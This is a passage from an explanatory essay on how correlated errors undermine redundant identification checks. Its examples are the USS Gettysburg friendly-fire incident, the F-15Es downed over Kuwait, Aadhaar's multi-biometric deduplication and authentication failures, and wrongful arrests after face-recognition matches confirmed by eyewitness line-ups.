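The cruiser was also recovering its own helicopter. Eyer explains that a cruiser shuts down much of its radar during such a landing to avoid harming the helicopter. He claims that at least one operator had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the shutdown, but that the crew labelled the jet a hostile missile when the radar detected it again. If he is right, the break in coverage caused the loss of earlier information about the jet, much as Uber's software discarded Elaine Herzberg's movement history when it reclassified her.

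### How a missing signal became evidence of a threat

While the jets were returning, a new team took over in the combat information center. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction, so the jets appeared to them as unknown contacts. According to Marine Corps Times, investigators blamed a false belief that IFF and Link 16 were working properly, made worse by distractions.

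That belief changed what an empty display meant because, as with the Tornado, how much a missing signal counts depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to show one. An invented example shows how badly the belief could mislead a crew that relied on both IFF and Link 16. In it, 20 friendly jets approach for every enemy missile, and missiles never produce a friendly signal. When both systems are working properly, IFF misses 2% of the jets and Link 16 misses 5%, independently of each other.

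| Condition of the equipment | Friendly jets that show neither signal | Probability that a silent track is a missile |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems healthy | 0.1% | 98% |
| Each fails to show half the jets, independently | 25% | 17% |
| One fault hides half the jets from both systems | 50% | 9% |

An operator who thinks both systems are working will be 98% sure that a contact is a missile when the true probability is 17% or less. The error is largest when one fault affects both systems, because the second missing signal then adds no evidence beyond the first.

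The belief that every jet had landed was a separate mistake, and it could have misled even a crew that knew about the faults. Believing this, such a crew might put the odds of a missile at 20:1 before checking for a friendly signal. If one fault hid half the jets from both systems, the absence of a signal would only double those odds, but that would still bring them to 40:1, again 98%. The two mistakes may also have been connected. If the crew concluded that the jets had landed partly because no friendly symbols remained on the display, they counted the same missing signals twice.

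A fault also undermines redundancy when it goes unnoticed for a long time. Suppose a system runs for an average of 100 days before it fails. If the crew notices at once and repairs it in an hour, it is out of service about 0.04% of the time. If each fault goes unnoticed for ten days, it is out of service about 9% of the time. Two such systems that fail independently would both be out of service for about one minute in 5.8 million in the first case and one minute in 121 in the second. Redundancy can make such delays more likely, because losing one system causes no immediate trouble while the others keep working.

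On Gettysburg, people knew about many of the faults but did not pass the information on properly. According to a Business Insider report copied by Ubiratã Online, the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the cruiser's main system for working with other units early in the deployment, which affected tracking, identification and weapons coordination. A known fault can still mislead people who were not told about it, and each change of watch is another chance for someone not to be told.

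A crew can also check for such faults using aircraft it already knows to be friendly, such as a jet that has just taken off. If IFF normally fails to show 2% of friendly aircraft, it will miss two known friends in a row only once in 2,500 times. If a fault hides half of them, it will miss two in a row one time in four. Two misses in a row would therefore be strong evidence of an equipment fault. Intermittent faults make this check less reliable, so the crew would have to repeat it throughout the watch.

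### Two missiles and almost five minutes without an order

The first jet, serving as a tanker, was approaching the carrier to land. Its crew saw the cruiser launch a missile and assumed it was aimed at a drone. The missile then turned towards them, and they ejected just before it struck.

About a minute later, the crew of a second jet, which the tanker had recently refuelled, saw another missile turn towards them. The pilot switched on the afterburners to outrun it. After its motor burned out, the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths (roughly 20 to 40 metres) behind the jet and hit the water. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

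The crew judged every jet that returned in those minutes using the same faulty equipment and the same beliefs, so the three misidentifications were not independent. After the first mistake, the others became far more likely.

At 2:25 a.m., the strike group's legal officer noticed that a track previously labelled as an anti-ship missile had turned blue, the colour for friendly units. A voice on the radio then called, "Stop shooting at us." Marine Corps Times reports that the battle watch captain, who supervised the fight for the strike group, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. According to TWZ, others called for a ceasefire, but the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear them.

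An order could have stopped the second launch only if it had arrived within about a minute. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigation still blamed the admiral in charge for not preventing the launch. Because no order came, other returning aircraft remained at risk for the rest of the five minutes.

The strike group used a system that Eyer calls "command by negation", in which a subordinate may act unless a superior objects. This saves time under attack. But silence counts as consent, so the subordinate may act whether a silent superior has checked the target and agrees, is confused, or has not heard the report.

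### The captain's decision and the fleet's software

The Navy attributed the shooting to human error as well as equipment problems. Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", given all the information available to him. They found that he had lost situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. They also found that watch teams across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting but did not challenge the mistake forcefully enough. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarizes the causes of the misidentification as too little joint training, the failure to challenge decisions on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group, without mentioning the software.

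Eyer's article gives two examples of information that might have stopped the engagement. He says an operator on the cruiser identified the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message stalled in the computer. He also says someone on the carrier announced by radio that the jet was friendly, but did not persist. If these claims are true, the strike group had correct identifications from two separate sources, but neither reached the captain clearly enough to change his decision.

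Navy officials told reporters that they had found the IFF fault across the fleet, not just on Gettysburg and other cruisers. They had also found other defects in Aegis software that posed risks to crews in combat. By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies, though one official's description of the work suggests it was unfinished. The Navy also introduced 15 training initiatives, and the investigating admiral recommended sending the report to dozens of units.

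The software faults removed friendly signals, and the crew's trust in the display made those faults so dangerous. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. Repairs make missing signals rarer, and training can teach a crew to question their absence. Repairs without that training could increase complacency, the same risk that Uber's test operators faced.

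Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who approved the investigation, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the strike group's equipment problems and limited proficiency. The Navy relieved Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, in January 2025, but Eyer points out that this was a change of command, not a formal dismissal for cause.

The Navy redacted many of the report's conclusions, including names and any punishments. Breaking Defense describes it as the most heavily redacted of four reports on accidents during the Truman's deployment. Without the missing passages, outsiders cannot determine how much each fault contributed or whether fixing one of them would have prevented the shooting.

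A technical fault can also prevent a friendly-fire loss. According to Ubiratã Online, a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly fired at an American MQ-9 drone in February 2024, but its missiles missed because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

### The three F-15Es shot down over Kuwait

At about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, a little over fourteen months after the Gettysburg incident, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during the US campaign against Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* quotes US Central Command's statement that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly hit the jets during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Figures from the US Congressional Research Service also list the losses as friendly fire, according to *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga,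 2026).

The Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles, one at each jet. According to Zougla's Greek account of the story, the Journal relied on three unnamed sources familiar with the initial findings, and Reuters could not verify the report. Central Command declined to comment further.

Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky* reports that video showed one F-15E falling with its tail fins destroyed and its engines burning, which fits a small missile fired from behind better than a large one fired from the ground. If the Kuwaiti pilot used heat-seeking missiles, which need no radar, the American crews may have had no warning.

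According to the same article, a drone had killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait shortly before, and Kuwaiti forces were on high alert. Investigators were examining whether IFF had worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the jets' planned routes and whether the two sides could communicate. The area's many radars and jammers may also have interfered with military communications. Strong interference could have disrupted IFF and radio contact together, but nobody has shown that it did.

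New Lines Magazine asks whether the F-15Es failed to send the right IFF signal or whether the Kuwaiti crew or software failed to recognise it. The remedy depends on the answer, because checking the American transponders would not reveal a fault in the Kuwaiti equipment. Neither government appears to have published an official cause by late September 2026.

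## Fingerprint, iris and face combined: identity checks and forged traits

Identity checks on people are ambiguous in the same way as IFF. A fingerprint that doesn't match may belong to an impostor or to the right person with a worn finger. India's Aadhaar system, which gives each resident a 12-digit number, therefore records ten fingerprints, both irises and the face. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) runs the system, and the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details* (2026) reports about 1.34 billion living holders.

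Aadhaar compares these traits in two ways. When someone enrols, it searches the whole database for an earlier record of the same person (de-duplication). If it misses an earlier record, that person gets a second number, and if it finds a false match, a new applicant can be left without one. When a holder later collects a benefit, the system compares them only with the record stored under their number (authentication). A missed match then means the rightful holder is rejected, and a false match means an impostor is accepted.

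### Why a search of a billion records needs several traits

If the traits of two different people match by chance with probability f, a search of N records produces at least one false match with probability

1 − (1 − f)^N

Koner, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Billion-scale Multi-modal Biometric Search*, describe a new de-duplication system that most of them built as UIDAI staff. With one finger, it recognises 97% of true pairs at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 comparisons. That is good enough to confirm a claimed identity, but a search of 1.5 billion records would return about 150,000 false matches for every new person. With all ten fingers, it recognises about 96% of true pairs at a false match rate of one in a billion, but 78% of searches would still return at least one false match.

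A stricter threshold would remove false matches but also miss more duplicates. The table shows the share of duplicates missed in a database of 20 million when the threshold is set so that only 0.1% of new people produce a false match.

| Traits compared | Duplicates missed |
|---|---|
| One iris | 85.5% |
| Face | 63.6% |
| One finger | 60.3% |
| Face and irises | 13.7% |
| Ten fingers | 1.3% |
| Ten fingers and face | 0.51% |
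| Ten fingers and irises | 0.14% |
| All three traits | 0.01% |

The last figure is doubtful, so the table is a better guide to what each trait adds than to the final error rate. Elsewhere Koner and colleagues count 18 misses among 37,835 known duplicates, or 0.05%, but their comparison of database sizes gives 0.28% for 20 million records. That rate rises to 4% for 220 million records because a larger database needs a stricter threshold. They had not yet tested the system on all 1.55 billion records, although the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *The Invisible Shield* (2026) reports that UIDAI had already used what appears to be the same technology for several states.

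### Adding up the scores

A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, 192 for a finger and 512 for a face or an iris. To compare two fingerprints, the system multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds the products, which gives a high score if the lists are similar. It then adds up the scores for all the traits, giving the face a weight of 12.5, each iris 6.25, each thumb or index finger 2.3, and every other finger 1.

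This is score-level fusion, in which the system combines the sources' scores before it makes any decision. Biometrics researchers distinguish it from decision-level fusion, which combines the separate decisions made from each source. In score-level fusion, a fingerprint that almost matches still adds to the total, whereas a vote would discard it. Koner and colleagues chose the weights by experiment, and the system can give sharp images more weight than blurred ones. If the sum passes the threshold, a person reviews the possible duplicate.

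### Daugman's warning about weak tests

John Daugman, the Cambridge computer scientist who devised the classical method of iris recognition, contributed to Aadhaar's design. His paper *Biometric decision landscapes* (2000) examines what happens when a system combines several tests, and his note *Combining Multiple Biometrics* shows with numbers how an extra test can make results worse.

He takes a weak test that makes each kind of error once in 100 cases and a strong one that makes each once in 1,000, and assumes their errors are independent. The first four rows of the table show his results for 100,000 impostors and 100,000 genuine users. The last row comes from the invented example below.

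| Method | False matches | Misses | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak test alone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Strong test alone | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Passing either test is enough | 1,099 | 1 | 1,100 |
| The user must pass both | 1 | 1,099 | 1,100 |
| Likelihood ratios of graded scores | 30 | 30 | 60 |

Both simple rules make 5.5 times as many errors as the strong test alone. Each nearly eliminates one kind of error but adds almost all of the weak test's errors of the other kind.

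Daugman's remedy is to move the weak test's threshold. A stricter threshold might cut its false matches to 0.02% and raise its misses to 10%. If passing either test is enough, the total then falls to about 130 errors. Daugman states that the weak test's false match rate must be less than twice the strong test's error rate. But if the aim is fewer total errors and the strong test's threshold stays fixed, his equations imply that this rate must be below about 0.1%, the strong test's error rate.

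The other reply is to weight each result by its likelihood ratio. A pass on the strong test is 999 times as likely from a genuine user as from an impostor, and a failure on the weak test is 99 times as likely from an impostor as from a genuine user. If the two disagree, the evidence favors the strong test's result by about ten to one. With equal numbers of genuine users and impostors, adding the weak test under this rule leaves the number of errors at 200, the same as with the strong test alone.

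To gain from the weak test, the system needs scores rather than passes and failures. Suppose the strong test's scores fall into four bands:

| Strong test's score | Genuine users | Impostors | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear match | 99,000 | 20 | 4,950 |
| Narrow match | 900 | 80 | about 11 |
| Narrow mismatch | 80 | 900 | about 1/11 |
| Clear mismatch | 20 | 99,000 | 1/4,950 |

The weak test's ratio of 99 outweighs a narrow result but not a clear one. The weak test therefore determines the outcome only in the 980 narrow cases in each group, and about ten of those outcomes are wrong. Adding the 20 errors among the clear results gives about 30 errors of each kind.

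This is consistent with Daugman's argument, which covered only combining verdicts. It also requires knowing how genuine users' and impostors' scores are distributed, and allowing for any correlation between the tests. Aadhaar's weighted sum is a simpler version of the same idea. Adding the logarithms of likelihood ratios is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, so a weighted sum of scores gives the same ranking as the product if the logarithm of each trait's ratio rises linearly with its score.

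### The published error rates and the later audit

UIDAI's *Role of Biometric Technology in Aadhaar Enrollment*, published in January 2012, gives error rates measured with 84 million people in the database. Searches for new people returned a false match 0.057% of the time, and the system missed 0.035% of duplicates. It could not identify 0.14% of people by their biometrics, so staff checked them by other means. UIDAI credited the accuracy partly to combining ten fingerprints with two irises. The system didn't then use the face to find duplicates.

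As UIDAI's head of technology, Nadhamuni reports the counts behind these rates in *Measurement of Very Large Scale Biometric Systems*: 2,309 false matches in 4 million searches and 11 misses among 32,000 duplicates. With so few misses, the true miss rate could easily have been half the measured rate or nearly twice it.

UIDAI used three commercial matching systems, and Nadhamuni's slides suggest that it found errors by comparing their answers and reviewing the disagreements. A more serious weakness of this method is that it would not reveal a duplicate that all three systems missed, just as comparing two versions of a program can't expose an error that both make. UIDAI also ran a test on 21,000 duplicates that it had identified from personal details. The results were comparable, but the images of these people seemed better than average.

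UIDAI expected about 0.5% of enrolments to be duplicates and only a few thousand of these to go undetected nationwide. Its rates give about 2,100 undetected duplicates for 1.2 billion enrolments. *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India*, a report by the country's Comptroller and Auditor General, says UIDAI had cancelled nearly 475,000 duplicate numbers by November 2019, more than 200 times as many. The matching systems may not have caused all of them, since UIDAI also issued numbers to young children without recording their fingerprints or irises. But UIDAI told the auditor that poor biometrics could produce duplicates, and the auditor found reports in Bengaluru of different people whose numbers had the same biometric data.

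False matches grew as well. In *biometric identification*, an independent analysis for the Centre for Internet and Society, Mathews used the 2012 results to estimate f at about 7 in a trillion. By the formula above, the rate of false matches would rise from 0.057% to about 0.8% at 1.2 billion records. Mathews calculated that false matches would make up 6% of all matches among the first 100 million people enrolled and 61% among the last 100 million.

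He expected up to 4.9 million false matches in all. By March 2019, about 8.9 million people had received their numbers through manual de-duplication, according to the auditor. Some may have needed manual checks for other reasons, but his warning does not seem exaggerated.

Mathews also found that f was about six times as high as the scanners' specifications implied. He had to guess UIDAI's matching rule, and he multiplied the scanners' error rates as if they were independent, so correlated errors could explain part of the difference.

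### Causes that spoil several traits

UIDAI added iris scans because its advisers feared that manual labour had worn down many people's fingerprints. In Nadhamuni's figures, 2.9% of people had poor fingerprints and 3.0% had poor irises. If these problems were independent, about 0.09% of people would have both, but the actual figure was 0.23%. The correlation is only about 0.05, yet it makes having both problems 2.6 times as common. Among 1.34 billion Aadhaar holders, 0.23% is about 3 million people.

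| Cause | Traits it can spoil | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Cut on one finger | One fingerprint | The other fingers, irises, face |
| Manual labour | Many or all fingerprints | Irises, face |
| Cataract | Often both irises | Fingerprints, face |
| Growing up | Face, if the old photograph is more than five years old | Fingerprints, irises |
| Old age | Fingerprints and irises | Sometimes the face |
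| Poor equipment or careless capture | Any trait recorded in that session | A new recording |
| Fraud by an enrolment operator | Any trait the operator substitutes | Checks on the operator |

A system has less redundancy than its number of traits suggests. Koner and colleagues note that the quality of a person's fingerprints is highly correlated from finger to finger, so having ten prints helps when one finger is cut but helps little when decades of field work have worn them all down. Problems during capture can also affect every trait at once. UIDAI wanted to exclude nobody, so it let operators record poor images by "forced capture" after four failed attempts. This left some people with records that later scans might not match.

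### People turned away

Most of Aadhaar's roughly 100 million daily authentications use only one trait, usually a single fingerprint or the face. The redundancy that protects enrolment is therefore often missing when a person collects food or a pension.

UIDAI told the auditor that 74% to 76% of fingerprint transactions succeeded in 2019–20, up from 70% to 72% three years earlier, but gave the auditor no evidence for the figures. Someone whose first attempt fails may still be accepted on a later one, but a worn finger is still worn at the next attempt, so the same people fail repeatedly. If attempts were instead independent, each with a 75% chance of success, only one person in 256 would fail four times in a row.

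*Aadhaar authentication failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh* counted 94,030 ration cards that failed authentication in December 2017. Biometric mismatch caused 92% of the failures, and 5,264 of the cards had also failed in November. The Wire's *Digital exclusion poor elderly face the brunt of Aadhaar based authentication errors* describes an elderly woman named Oram, whose fingers had become too bent to place on a scanner. After authentication failed, she received no food rations or pension for the last 16 months of her life.

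A second trait would have helped some of these people but not all. Prajavani's *ಸವೆದ ಬೆರಳಚ್ಚು* ("Worn fingerprints") reports on elderly people in the Haveri district of Karnataka whose fingerprints and irises both failed. An 85-year-old woman had gone a year without her pension. A 75-year-old man blamed his worn fingerprints on farm and household work, and he couldn't update his record because the scanners couldn't read his irises either. Biometric Update's *High rates of Aadhaar biometric verification failure leads to UIDAI scrutiny* reports that members of parliament from several parties raised the same two problems in 2025.

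Face authentication is an alternative, but Rainforest Journalism Fund's *No Match* (2026) reports that it has excluded many pensioners in Rajasthan. People with no readable trait need a procedure that doesn't depend on biometrics. Gajbhiye's *Latur* describes one that officials in Maharashtra set up in 2026 so that elderly farmers whose fingerprints can't be scanned could still get debt relief.

Better matching can also help. Koner and colleagues report that combining their fingerprint software with a commercial product roughly halved authentication failures, with the largest gains among elderly people and manual labourers. The need for reliable alternatives is growing. In *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory*, Burt (2026) reported that India would require biometric authentication for subsidised cooking gas from 1 October.

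False matches can deny people service too. ETV Bharat's *Kerala Identical Twins Face Aadhaar Biometric Glitch, Schooling And Scholarships At Risk* (2026) describes twin brothers who had waited about two years for their Aadhaar cards. Their family said officials blamed the similarity of the boys' fingerprints and irises. Identical twins normally differ in both, so an operator may instead have mixed up the boys at enrolment.

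### When one forged trait outweighs the rest

From about 2009, experiments showed that forging one trait could defeat some systems that combine several. Engineers had expected combined systems to resist forgery because an impostor would have to copy several traits. Ross, in *An Introduction to Multibiometrics*, lists deterring such attacks among the expected benefits. Experimenters commonly gave an impostor a score on one trait like the real owner's, left the other scores unchanged, and counted how often the combined score passed.

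Suppose a system multiplies the likelihood ratios of a fingerprint and a face and accepts anyone whose product is at least 100. An impostor presents a perfect copy of the owner's fingerprint, which has a ratio of 1,000,000. The impostor's own face has a ratio of 1/1,000. The product is 1,000, so the system accepts the impostor even though the face clearly doesn't match. A rule that required both traits to match would have rejected the impostor.

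The error is in the fingerprint's ratio, which is correct only for impostors who use their own fingers. If one impostor in 1,000 has a perfect copy of the owner's fingerprint, such a high score is only about 1,000 times as probable from the owner as from an impostor. With this correction, the product falls to about 1 and the system rejects the impostor. But it also rejects some owners. An owner whose badly lit face has a ratio of 1/100 would previously have passed with a product of 10,000 and now fails with 10.

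These experiments concerned impostors who want to match someone else's record, whereas a person who wants a second Aadhaar number must avoid matching their own. If Aadhaar applies its iris weight to each eye and every trait has the same maximum score, the face accounts for 31% of the highest possible sum. Someone who enrols again with their own face but other people's fingers and irises would therefore lose more than two-thirds of the score that should be used to detect them.

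Operators have also combined different people's traits in one record, sometimes to help residents whose own traits could not be read. Nadhamuni's slides appear to link such records to 40% of suspected duplicates. These records are a particular problem for systems that search by one trait first and compare the others only for the candidates found, because a borrowed fingerprint leads the search to the wrong people. UIDAI's *Annual Report 2024-25* still mentions fraud by enrolment agents as a concern.

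### Detecting forgeries

Aadhaar's newer software tries to detect a forgery before comparing the traits. Koner and colleagues report these rates from their own tests:

| Trait | Examples of forgeries | Forgeries detected | Genuine samples rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Silicone, latex, wax, wood glue | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Face | Printed photographs, video replays | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Iris | Printed eyes, patterned lenses, artificial eyes | 99.0% | 1.0% |

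Checking several traits also creates more chances for a false alarm. If the three detectors err independently, they would flag about 2% of honest people, or about 20,000 in every million enrolments. If one applicant in 1,000 used a forged face, those million enrolments would include 1,000 forgeries, and the detectors would catch 995 of them. But only about 5% of the people flagged would be cheating, and staff would have to examine the honest people without wrongly refusing them.

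A test for artificial material also won't detect an operator who lends a real finger or an applicant who presents a toe. Koner and colleagues use separate software to look for toe prints and mixed traits, but give no error rates for it.

Computer-generated images are useful to defenders as well as forgers. Koner and colleagues suggest using generated fingerprints and artificially aged faces to train matching networks on a wider range of people. Their face detector's 99.5% figure covers printed, cut-out and wrapped photographs and replayed video, but not generated faces that an attacker feeds directly into the software, bypassing the camera.

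## Face recognition confirmed by a witness: wrongful arrests

Aadhaar's enrolment search compares fingerprints, irises and a face, but police looking for an unknown suspect often have only a face from a security camera. Many forces therefore require officers to confirm a software match with other evidence. In many wrongful arrests, that evidence came from a witness who picked the same person from a set of photos. The witness judges the same resemblance that the software has already measured, so the witness's choice is not an independent second source.

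### From a camera image to a line-up

ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), filed on behalf of a man whom police arrested after a false match, describes how a face recognition search works. An operator loads a probe image, which shows the unknown person. As in an Aadhaar search, the software gives each stored photo, usually a mugshot or a driving-licence picture, a similarity score. It then returns a list of the closest faces, sometimes hundreds, and an officer or examiner chooses one person from it. Police may then show a witness a photo line-up of that person and several "fillers", people they know to be innocent.

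The chance that two photos show the same person depends on their similarity score, how many similar faces the database contains, and whether the culprit is in it. If the culprit is missing, every name the search returns is wrong. A similarity score of 93% therefore does not mean a 93% chance that the photos show the same person.

### Why the line-up adds so little

A face search selects people who look like the culprit. If it leads police to an innocent person, that person probably resembles the culprit, so a witness is far more likely to pick them than a random innocent person. Police choose the lineup's fillers to resemble the suspect, so the fillers usually look less like the culprit than the suspect does, which can make a mistaken pick even more likely.

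In a hypothetical case, police search one million photos with software that wrongly matches one in 100,000 photos of other people. The search returns about ten look-alikes. Half the time, the list also includes the culprit, and the officer picks the culprit for the line-up in half of those cases. So the person in the line-up is the culprit 25% of the time, or odds of 1:3.

A witness picks the culprit 60% of the time and a random innocent person 3% of the time. The witness's choice therefore has a likelihood ratio of 60/3, or 20, by the Bayesian rule given earlier. If the witness picks an innocent look-alike 30% of the time, the ratio is only 2.

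| Suspect, if innocent | How often the witness picks that person | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the person picked is the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random person | 3% | 20 | 87% |
| Look-alike | 30% | 2 | 40% |
| Look-alike whom the witness can't tell from the culprit | 60% | 1 | 25% |

An officer who treats the witness as an independent source will be 87% sure that the suspect is guilty, when the suspect is more likely to be innocent. The last row is a realistic possibility. In The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, says the software may find someone so similar to the culprit that many people couldn't tell them apart.

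A larger database is more likely to include the culprit, but it also contains closer look-alikes. Florida's police system, FACES, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. At the false-match rate in the example, a search of that many images would return about 385 false matches.

### Robert Williams and the Detroit rules

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reports that software had matched his driving-licence photo to the shop's security video. A Michigan state examiner had picked his photo from the hundreds the search returned. She later testified that she "loved" the growth pattern of his facial hair and the thickness of his lips.

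Police then put Williams's photo in a line-up, and a security contractor who had seen the thief only on the shop's video picked him. The software, the examiner and the contractor had all judged the same recording. One of Williams's lawyers told Michigan Public, in *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), that using face searches this way amounts to creating a "rigged lineup" by computer.

Detroit police also arrested Michael Oliver in 2019 and Porcha Woodruff in 2023 after a false match and a line-up. Yu and Wessler point out in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* that each differed visibly from the suspect. Oliver had tattoos covering his arms, and Woodruff was eight months pregnant.

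Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000, without admitting liability. The agreement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), binds the police to new rules:

| Stage | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Search | Only for serious violent crimes or first-degree home invasion, and only with a suitable image |
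| Choice from the list | A second examiner and a supervisor must agree |
| Decision to hold a line-up | Other reliable evidence must already link the suspect to the crime |
| Line-up | The witness must have seen the culprit in person, and an officer who doesn't know which photo shows the suspect presents the photos one at a time |
| Arrest or warrant request | Police need independent evidence beyond the match and the line-up, and two commanders must approve |

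Police must also attach to any warrant request a report that discloses the probe image, its defects and any editing. The report must state how many other photos of the suspect the database contains and when each was taken. This could expose a weak match, for instance if the search returned one old photo but none of several newer ones.

The rules requiring other evidence do the most to prevent a repeat of the Williams case. The second examiner and the supervisor can catch a careless choice, but they see the same image and may be misled by the same resemblance. An officer who doesn't know the suspect can't steer the witness, but a look-alike will still stand out. The rules also bar photos that came from the face search, although another photo of the same person would probably look as much like the culprit.

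By contrast, the location of a phone doesn't depend on anyone's face. Suppose that half of all culprits, but only one look-alike in 1,000, had a phone near the scene. Finding the suspect's phone there would have a likelihood ratio of 500. In the invented example, it would raise the odds after the line-up from 2:3 to 1,000:3, a probability of more than 99%.

The agreement also required Detroit to audit arrests and warrants that followed face searches between 2017 and August 2023, and to notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

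### What the Washington Post found

In January 2025, The Washington Post reported that such shortcuts were common. It obtained records from 23 police departments that were detailed enough to assess, while another 17 supplied records that were too vague. It found that 15 of the 23 had arrested people after a software match without any independent evidence of their guilt. Most of these arrests broke the departments' own rules. The figures count departments, so they don't show what share of searches led to a wrongful arrest.

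The newspaper identified eight people whom police had wrongly arrested. Ordinary checks could probably have cleared most of them before the arrests. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else.

Christopher Gatlin's case shows that an investigation can look thorough while relying on very little information. In December 2020, two men beat a security guard on a railway platform near St Louis. Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit* describes the probe image as blurry and taken from above, with a hood and a medical mask partly covering the attacker's face. The face recognition search still returned several names from a database of more than 250,000 mugshots, and detectives chose Gatlin, although nothing else connected him to the crime.

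The guard had suffered a brain injury and told officers that he hardly remembered his attackers. He first leaned towards another man's photo. An officer then urged him to think about the attacker's complexion and to picture the men in a hat, and he picked Gatlin. His choice was the only evidence in the complaint against Gatlin, who spent at least 16 months in jail. Because the guard remembered so little and was prompted so heavily, he would probably have picked Gatlin whether or not Gatlin was guilty, so the likelihood ratio of his choice is close to 1. A judge ruled in 2024 that prosecutors couldn't use the identification, and they dropped the charges.

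### Wrongful arrests reported since

By April 2026, Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had counted 14 wrongful arrests after false matches. According to the Dillon complaint, there were 15 by June, and in more than half of them a witness picked the wrong person from a photo line-up. By September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group at New York University, put the number at at least 16, as reported in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. The true number is probably higher, because police rarely disclose that they used a face search.

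The table shows six cases that became public after the newspaper's investigation. Some details come from lawsuits that are still in progress.

| Person and place of residence | Check after the search | Evidence that police overlooked or discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Kimberlee Williams, Oklahoma | Officers compared photos | Social media posts placing her in Oklahoma, and an unexplained name on a fraudulent cheque |
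| Robert Dillon, Florida | Line-up, shown to someone who hadn't seen the crime | Number-plate records, his presence at work and a home more than 300 miles away |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio, Nebraska | A detective compared photos | His presence at work in Nebraska, and a different head shape and haircut |
| Trevis Williams, arrested in New York | Visual identification | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |
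| Angela Lipps, Tennessee | Disputed | Financial and travel records, and a tattoo on her neck |
| Jalil Richardson, North Carolina | Line-up, shown to a witness and his brother | Time cards from his work and a home 400 miles away |

The suspect in Dillon's case had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's where he was said to be a regular customer. Dillon lived 300 miles away, which is strong evidence of his innocence. The search also began with a poor image. According to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), the lawsuit alleges that an officer used his phone to photograph the security video on a screen instead of taking a copy.

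In Kimberlee Williams's case, one face recognition search led to warrants in three Maryland counties and six months in jail. A bank investigator sent the suspect's picture to an email list, and someone on the list ran the search and replied with her name. The investigator told police in the first county about the search. Police in the other two learned only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. That case rested on the same match, though it looked like separate evidence against her.

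Showing Richardson's line-up to two people may have added less confirmation than it seems, because both saw the same suspect and a close resemblance could have misled them both. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that police held Richardson for 86 days before prosecutors dropped the charges.

Lipps also spent almost six months in jail, accused of bank theft in Fargo, North Dakota. Her lawsuit says police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. Fargo denies relying on the match alone, but Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that the city admits it had no written policy on face recognition and gave its officers no training in it.

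### When the match is correct but the suspect is innocent

Some wrongful arrests would have happened even with perfect face recognition software. In Jacksonville, someone copied photos of a man from the internet and sent them to an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026), which calls him Nick, reports that face recognition correctly identified him as the person in the photos. Police then arrested him without doing the basic work that would have led them to the sender.

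In Miami, a bank investigator gave police video of the wrong customer. Face recognition software correctly identified the man in it as Jason Vernau, who had cashed a legitimate cheque at that branch on the day of a fraud. He spent three days in jail, although checking his bank records or the time of the transaction would have cleared him.

A line-up or a second face search would only have confirmed both errors. The police needed evidence that connected the person to the crime as well as to the picture.

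### Whether a second algorithm or an examiner helps

A second algorithm removes only the false matches that it doesn't share with the first. In the invented example, if the second algorithm's errors were independent and just as rare, it would almost certainly reject all ten look-alikes. If it instead accepted a third of them, three or four would remain.

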